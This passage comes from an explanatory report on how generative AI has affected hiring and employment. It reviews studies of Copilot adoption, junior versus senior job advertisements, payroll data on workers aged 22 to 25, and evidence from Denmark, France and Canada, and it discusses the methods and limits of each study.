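Raymond and Dillon then estimated how much of the wider slump Copilot could explain. Average technical hiring at their companies fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1. Their estimate depends on which companies the measured effect applies to.

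| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every company has the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that adopted because of a review have the adoption effect | 3.0 | 19% |
| Every adopter has the adoption effect | 8.1 | 51% |

The last assumption is the weakest, because companies that adopted without waiting for a review may have responded differently. The estimates also leave out candidates who found work at other companies. Even if that assumption holds, about half of the fall came from something other than Copilot, and the study can't show how much of that half came from interest rates, overhiring, the tax change or other uses of AI.

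### Junior and senior vacancies

Job advertisements also shifted towards experienced programmers, but researchers disagree about when and how much. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared US software developer advertisements in Lightcast's data from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Junior advertisements, which asked for up to three years' experience, fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones, which asked for at least four.

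The study also checked whether this was part of a wider move away from inexperienced technical staff. Junior software advertisements fell by a further 11% to 13% relative to junior advertisements in other computer occupations. Mechanical engineering, which requires similar education but involves more physical work, showed no clear break.

The average experience that employers asked for in software job advertisements rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. This was mainly because employers asked for more experience under the same titles, such as "software engineer". If the mix of titles had stayed the same and only the requirements for each title had changed, the average would have risen by about 0.35 years, compared with about 0.01 if only the mix had changed.

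This finding makes the fall in junior advertisements harder to interpret. An employer who raises the requirement for a job from three years to four removes a junior advertisement and adds a senior one. Starting from 100 of each, eight such changes would leave 92 junior and 108 senior advertisements, a 15% fall in junior advertisements relative to senior ones. The measured fall could therefore be largely due to employers raising requirements for the same jobs. Applicants with little experience lose out either way, but the number of programming jobs need not have fallen.

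AI may not be the only reason for the higher requirements. Westby and colleagues note that earlier research found employers ask for more experience when many people are looking for work. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, Meta and Amazon began large layoffs that put more experienced programmers on the market. The gap also appeared almost at once, whereas hiring at Raymond and Dillon's companies began to fall about five months after a contract review. Mechanical engineering is an imperfect comparison because it did not go through the same boom and layoffs as software.

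Even junior software advertisements that listed an AI or machine learning skill fell, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, a 46% drop (the paper gives 86% because it divides by the later number). Senior ones fell by 9%. The shift to senior staff was also larger at big employers. This supports the AI explanation because big employers adopt AI more often, but big technology companies had also overhired, which may explain part of the difference.

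The New York Fed found no shift to senior staff across all highly exposed occupations combined, as advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved broadly in parallel through 2025. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, also question whether AI explains the shortage of entry-level jobs, though Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer.

The two findings are compatible if the effect is specific to coding. Raymond and Dillon found that neither the amount of coding in a job nor its seniority predicted the fall in hiring by itself. Only junior jobs with a lot of coding were affected, and averaging them with customer service, finance and other exposed work could hide the effect. The New York Fed also used Lightcast's division into junior and senior jobs, which may be less sensitive to a change from three years' experience to four.

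### Fewer exposed jobs or different ones

Employers in the occupations most exposed to AI can advertise fewer jobs or change what the jobs involve. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a September 2026 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Dodini and Smith studied the number of advertisements in Texas. They compared occupations within the same industry so that a slump in technology companies would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Occupations whose share of automatable tasks was ten percentage points higher had 5% fewer advertisements by the end of 2023, relative to less exposed ones, and about 8% fewer by early 2025. Results were similar nationally.

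Companies that existed throughout the period cut back by similar amounts, so new firms that need fewer people don't explain the fall. Dodini and Smith estimate that exposure to AI automation reduced total job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

The Dallas and New York economists used the same source of advertisements and exposure measures based on Claude use, but interpreted the evidence differently. Comparing jobs within an industry is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the effect of the software slump, because developers are among the most exposed workers in banking and retail as well as in technology. If a bank stopped hiring developers because of interest rates and kept hiring cashiers, the Dallas method would count the difference as an effect of AI. The gap's growth after 2023 is harder to explain that way, so it is the better evidence for an AI effect.

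Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in total job advertisements at companies that adopted AI, using data on more than a million US firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it had asked for AI or machine learning skills. This definition tends to pick out companies that build AI, which were probably expanding anyway. Advertisements for some occupations could still have fallen if companies advertised other jobs instead.

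Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured both responses. They used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge whether generative AI could greatly shorten each one. They then divided the advertisements into groups by occupation, industry and seniority. If s is a group's share of all advertisements and e is its average exposure, the change in overall exposure is

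ΔE = sum(Δs × e) + sum(s × Δe) + sum(Δs × Δe)

The first term measures the change in which jobs employers advertise, the second the change in what those jobs involve, and the third the interaction between the two. Suppose software makes up 20% of advertisements and has an exposure of 60%, while nursing makes up the rest and has an exposure of 10%. Overall exposure is 20%. If software's share falls to 15% and its exposure to 50%, overall exposure falls to 16%. Software's smaller share lowers overall exposure by 2.5 percentage points and the change in software tasks lowers it by 2, while the interaction raises it by 0.5.

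From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the actual fall in exposure, and changes in the tasks accounted for 39.5%. For senior jobs, changes in which jobs were advertised accounted for 71%. The pattern for junior jobs was more mixed, as employers both advertised different jobs and rewrote the tasks in those that remained.

The fall in exposure is not enough to show that AI caused it, because a software slump caused entirely by interest rates would also look like employers moving away from exposed jobs. Changes to the tasks within jobs are somewhat stronger evidence of AI's effect, because higher interest rates give employers no obvious reason to remove the particular tasks that a language model can do. Overall exposure also partly recovered after 2023, which suggests that employers were not simply abandoning exposed work.

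Khosravi and Liu found a similar change in the mix of advertised jobs across many countries, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. The employers most exposed to AI cut the share of jobs that are easiest to automate and advertised more work requiring judgement and communication. The study tracked 37,395 company-country pairs, using 77.8 million advertisements from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. LinkUp, which collects job listings from employers' websites, supplied the data.

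In advanced economies, the chance that an exposed company advertised any job in a given quarter fell by more than ten percentage points after ChatGPT's release, before most of the change in the mix of jobs advertised. LinkUp's summary, that companies changed what they hire for more than how much they hire, therefore understates the early cutbacks in these countries. Interest rates were also rising in many of them when ChatGPT was released.

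### The senior jobs that came back

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase in US software advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. The other 63% came from jobs whose titles didn't mention AI. The senior and AI groups overlap, since a "senior AI engineer" belongs to both. Their shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the increase came from senior jobs with AI in the title.

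Indeed's researchers see growing demand for experienced people who can work with AI. The 71% senior share of the recovery would be stronger evidence of this if they had also given the senior share of existing advertisements. If that share was already two thirds, the recovery favoured senior jobs only slightly. The net figure also can't show whether junior advertisements grew slowly or employers gave more jobs senior titles.

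LinkUp's figures suggest that listings for junior and senior staff did diverge. Listings tagged as entry-level fell from more than 60,000 in early 2022 to fewer than 20,000 in early 2026. Most of the fall came after 2024, when the number had recovered to the mid-50,000s. The tag covers less than 1% of LinkUp's listings, so it misses most jobs that a new graduate could do.

Over the same four years, listings mentioning "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's company to connect AI to its systems, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000. Most of the increase came in the last year. These builder roles usually require senior engineering skills and experience with clients, so employers are unlikely to fill them with graduates whose main advantage is speed with a coding assistant. The listings are far fewer than the 113,000 software engineers US companies hired in a year, so these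 roles explain little of the recovery by themselves, but they are consistent with its shift towards experienced staff.

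## Employment records: young workers, and why national totals barely move

Job advertisements record what employers ask for, while payroll records count the people who have jobs. US payroll records up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has also fallen behind in Denmark and France, although companies there that use AI have not cut their total staff more than other companies.

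### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, calculated the 19% from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. Keeping the same firms throughout means that a client joining or leaving ADP isn't mistaken for hiring or firing. The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, split them into five groups and tracked the number of workers of each age in each group.

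Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is the ratio of the two levels:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

or 19% below 1. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

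These two fifths accounted for 66% of all workers in a similar ADP sample described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). They include marketing and sales managers as well as programmers, so the study measures a broad divide among young workers rather than a collapse in a few jobs.

One result points more specifically to AI. The researchers used Anthropic's records to measure how often people hand an occupation's tasks over to Claude and how often they work through them with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often tasks were handed over, and this link weakened with age. Working through tasks with Claude had no clear link to employment among young workers and a small positive link among workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, though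 the records cover Claude's customers, who write an unusual amount of code.

### From 13% to 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13% in August 2025, 16% in the November 2025 version of the paper, and 19% in the August 2026 version. The first two figures come from a regression that controls for shocks to each firm, while the 19% is a plain comparison of growth rates, so it can't be compared directly with them. By the plain comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025, and it widened by four points in about a year.

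The regression deals with the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happen to work for struggling firms. If start-ups hurt by high interest rates employ many young programmers, exposed employment will fall for reasons unrelated to AI. For each age group, the researchers estimated

log E(y_fqt) = a_fq + b_ft + g_qt

Here y is the number of workers at firm f in exposure group q in month t. The term a captures how many such workers the firm normally employs, and b absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in that month. The term g measures the remaining change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed. If an insurer cuts its young staff by 10% in every kind of job, b absorbs the cut. But if it stops hiring young claims analysts while still hiring young people for the post room, g captures the difference.

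In November 2025 the researchers estimated a decline of 15 log points, or about 14% (1 − e^−0.15), for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. The published 16% seems to come from measuring the decline against the smaller, later number (e^0.15 − 1).

The same method gives weaker results on the newest data. Using the first version's rules for which firms to include, Brynjolfsson and colleagues now find a fall of 5.3 log points in the most exposed fifth, down from 11.7, which could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The next most exposed fifth shows a fall of 12.8 log points (p = 0.02). Looser rules give falls of 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both statistically significant. Between versions, the researchers improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure scores and filled in missing codes, and they acknowledge that the within-firm estimates were sensitive to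 these changes. Part of the 19% therefore probably reflects which firms young people in exposed jobs work for.

The next table shows how other checks affect the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Sample or control | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations and firms, no controls | −19.3 | 3.3 |
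| Without computer occupations | −19.0 | 3.4 |
| Without technology firms | −16.6 | 3.3 |
| Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.4 | 3.8 |
| Controlling for remote work | −18.5 | 4.7 |
| Controlling for the share of graduates | −5.9 | 7.5 |

Only controlling for education makes a large difference. In a longer-running sample of firms with records since 2018, it halves the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.1. But this control may remove part of AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures how much AI affects it. Education and exposure to AI are also hard to separate, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

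Splitting the occupations by education gives evidence both for and against a weak graduate job market as the explanation. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. That looks like a weak market for graduates in general. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this divide extends to workers aged up to 30. A shortage of graduate jobs can't directly explain that divide.

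Exposed young workers did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their employment relative to the least exposed group rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The early gain was gone by November 2022, and the remaining fall of roughly 17 points took them below their 2018 and 2019 level, so the decline is more than a return to normal.

Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and a falling junior share of hiring. Lambert and Schindler found, in data from online professional profiles, that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on ADP's records and found the opposite, so the result depends on the data.

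### Companies that adopt AI

Comparing occupations can't show that the companies hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore looked for adopters in job advertisements. They took it as a sign that a company was using generative AI if it advertised for "GenAI integrators", people who bring the technology into a company's work. An example would be an insurer hiring an engineer to connect a language model to its claims system. They then followed staff numbers in résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms.

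After firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that had not, while their senior employment hardly changed. The fall was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and employers increasingly dropped tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

Companies that advertise for integrators differ from others in ways that could affect junior hiring. Schubert found generative AI in the advertisements of only 3.6% of employers, and Raymond and Dillon found that companies with Copilot were larger and had hired unusually heavily in 2021. Comparing junior with senior staff helps separate the effect of AI from these differences, because a general slump in business would normally affect both groups. The concentration of losses in exposed occupations also helps. But a company that had hired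 too many graduates in 2021 would later cut junior recruitment and leave senior staff alone, whether or not it used AI. Hiring integrators would also add to the senior count if, as seems likely, most of them are experienced.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reached a different conclusion by asking workers directly. In the late 2024 round of its Danish survey, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard then used official employment records to compare workers and workplaces.

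They found the American pattern in Denmark too, with early-career employment declining in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career staff more than other workplaces. Their total employment, wage bill and mix of hires had not changed either. This was also true of workplaces that provided training and their own chatbots.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% on individual users' earnings or hours, and they found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations surveyed, including software development. They conclude that employers had adapted to AI by reorganising tasks. Of the chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of those whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were more likely than non-users to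 have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

The two teams measure different kinds of adoption. An employer that advertises for an integrator is filling a builder role and is probably planning to change how it works. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot requires much less of a company. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of general tools like chatbots, and their own measure is better for that purpose. But about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did not promote them, so if chatbots had an effect, the gap between the two kinds of workplace would understate it.

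The Danish result is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the weakness in young people's employment through 2024. If AI were the cause, their employment should have fallen more at employers that had adopted it, unless companies were cutting back in anticipation. The result can't show what happened afterwards, when coding agents became common. In the ADP sample, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew from about 13 points in 2024 to about 20 in mid-2026.

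### France and Canada

The findings for France are much like those for Denmark. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. But total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

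Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the central bank's estimate of 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in France among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations and adds that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. That overlap makes it as hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work in France as in the United States.

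Canada's national statistics agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). In the ADP data, by contrast, young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. A weak economy or more competition for entry-level work would produce the Canadian pattern even if AI had no effect.

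### Why totals barely move

A large loss in a small group barely changes the national total. If employment elsewhere stays the same, a change of g in a group that holds a share s of all jobs changes total employment by s × g. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.53 million software developers in May 2022, about 1% of the 148 million jobs in its survey. A 10% fall would eliminate about 153,000 developer jobs and lower total employment by 0.1%.

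| Group | Share of all jobs | Fall in the group | Fall in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software developers | 1.0% | 10% (assumed) | 0.10% |
| US computer and mathematical workers | 4% | 10% (assumed) | 0.4% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths, ADP sample | 4.2% | 11% (measured) | 0.46% |

The 4.2% in the last row is approximate. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. ADP's clients employ more people in exposed occupations than the average US employer does, so the national share is probably lower.

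US payroll employment grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 0.07% a month. The 10% fall in developers would cancel about six weeks of that growth, and the loss in the last row would cancel about six months. Spread over three and a half years, either loss would be very hard to see in the monthly jobs figures, and the figures would not show what caused it.

Even among workers aged 22 to 25, growth in less exposed occupations offset much of the loss in more exposed ones. The more exposed occupations had 57% of these workers and shrank by 11%, which lowered the group's total employment by about 6%. The less exposed occupations had the other 43% and grew by 10%, which raised it by about 4%. Total employment in the age group therefore fell by only about 2%.

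Lower turnover also hides the effect. Suppose 20 people leave a company of 100 each year and it hires 20 replacements. If only 14 leave and it replaces them, it still has 100 staff, but applicants have 30% fewer openings. In the United States and France, hiring and departures have fallen together. Headcounts can therefore stay level while it becomes much harder to get a first job.

Small losses in total employment neither establish nor rule out AI effects. The French Treasury's review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few companies have adopted AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reviews several US studies that find no relationship between AI exposure and aggregate employment, and one, using data through 2024, that finds more exposed sectors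 gained jobs.

### Places and entry routes

Job losses too small to notice nationally can be large in one city. If computer workers hold 12% of the jobs in a technology centre and 2% in a farming region, a 10% cut in their number would lower total employment by 1.2% in the first and 0.2% in the second, not counting any jobs lost at restaurants and shops that depend on their spending.

The ADP figures vary by region as this would suggest. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Each figure covers the same broad group of occupations, so something other than the number of such jobs in the West made young people's employment fall faster there.

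Faster adoption of AI is one possible explanation. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, the same group's employment fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest where they use it least. But states with many Claude users probably have many programmers too, and they had more technology companies to cut back after 2021. The regional figures combine all the most exposed jobs, so they don't show how much of the fall came from the spread of AI and how much from the software slump.

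Most of the losses fall on people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after 2022, hiring rates for young workers fell more in these occupations than in others. Departures also fell at least as much in exposed occupations, whereas layoffs would have raised them. A graduate who already had a programming job was therefore relatively safe, while someone who graduated two years later faced reduced hiring. Payroll records include people only once they are employed, so the records can't show what happened to those who were never hired.

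The researchers suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from practice, which experienced staff also have. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles for each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practice. The result for book learning is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates, so it adds little to the evidence on education.

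### Gains and losses within software

An employer that uses AI may need fewer people to write routine code but more people to build AI into its products. Occupation codes don't distinguish between these two groups, so payroll figures for software developers show only the net effect.

Suppose a country has 1,000 developers, of whom 100 build AI systems. If that group grows to 150 while the number of other developers falls from 900 to 850, the total stays at 1,000. A researcher looking only at the total would conclude that AI had no effect, even though 50 jobs had disappeared and 50 different ones had appeared. The new jobs may not suit the people who would have filled the old ones. In Indeed's figures, most of the recent growth in software job advertisements was in senior roles.

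Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's payroll records had fallen by nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of more experienced developers held up. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones, although the difference later shrank. The researchers suggest that companies may have stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would raise young developers' average pay even if nobody got a bigger pay rise.

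Many early estimates of AI's effect on jobs rely on data from software because companies adopted coding assistants first and kept good records of their use. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot is among the best evidence that AI reduced hiring, but it offers little evidence about a tool for bookkeepers. Software also has an unusual amount of work building AI systems, which helps offset its job losses. A call centre that automates enquiries may create a few engineering jobs, but probably not for its former agents. Losses in other exposed occupations could therefore be smaller than in software because adoption is slower, or eventually larger because those occupations gain less from the new work.

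### Exposed jobs outside software

In the ADP data, the gap for young workers is not mainly a software effect. Leaving out computer occupations reduces it only from 19.3 points to 19.0. The estimates for the less exposed groups don't change, so practically all the computer occupations must be in the most exposed fifth. If they held a fifth of that group's young workers, their own gap would be about 20.5 points, compared with 19.0 for the rest. Leaving out technology firms reduces the gap by 14%. The first test still includes salespeople at software companies, and the second still includes developers at banks, so leaving out both computer occupations and technology firms would be a stricter test.

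Customer service is the clearest case. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports large declines in employment among early-career customer service workers and software developers, and growth among young home health aides, whose work is much less exposed to AI. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that the number of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew.

National surveys only partly support the wider pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for workers aged 22 to 25. Each figure is the growth of the most exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024 minus the growth of the least exposed fifth.

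| Sector | ADP (percentage points) | National survey (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but this sector contains most software companies, so the agreement is weaker evidence of an effect outside software than it appears. In education, health and public administration, the sources disagree completely. Some of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, since counting respondents without weights reduces the survey's estimate from +24.5 to +11.2. The estimate is still positive, so young people in exposed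 jobs at schools, hospitals and public offices were gaining ground nationally up to 2024.

The evidence from software therefore applies best to other office work in business services, such as insurance claims or customer enquiries, and poorly to teaching and nursing. Accounting is harder to place. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) ranks accounting, administrative and secretarial occupations as the most exposed to generative AI in France. The most exposed group includes about 4.5 million employees, nearly 63% of them women, compared with 49.5% of all employees. The ranking measures what AI could do in these jobs, not how many jobs have been lost. If effects like those in software reach these jobs, the people affected will be very different from the young programmers in most of the early studies.
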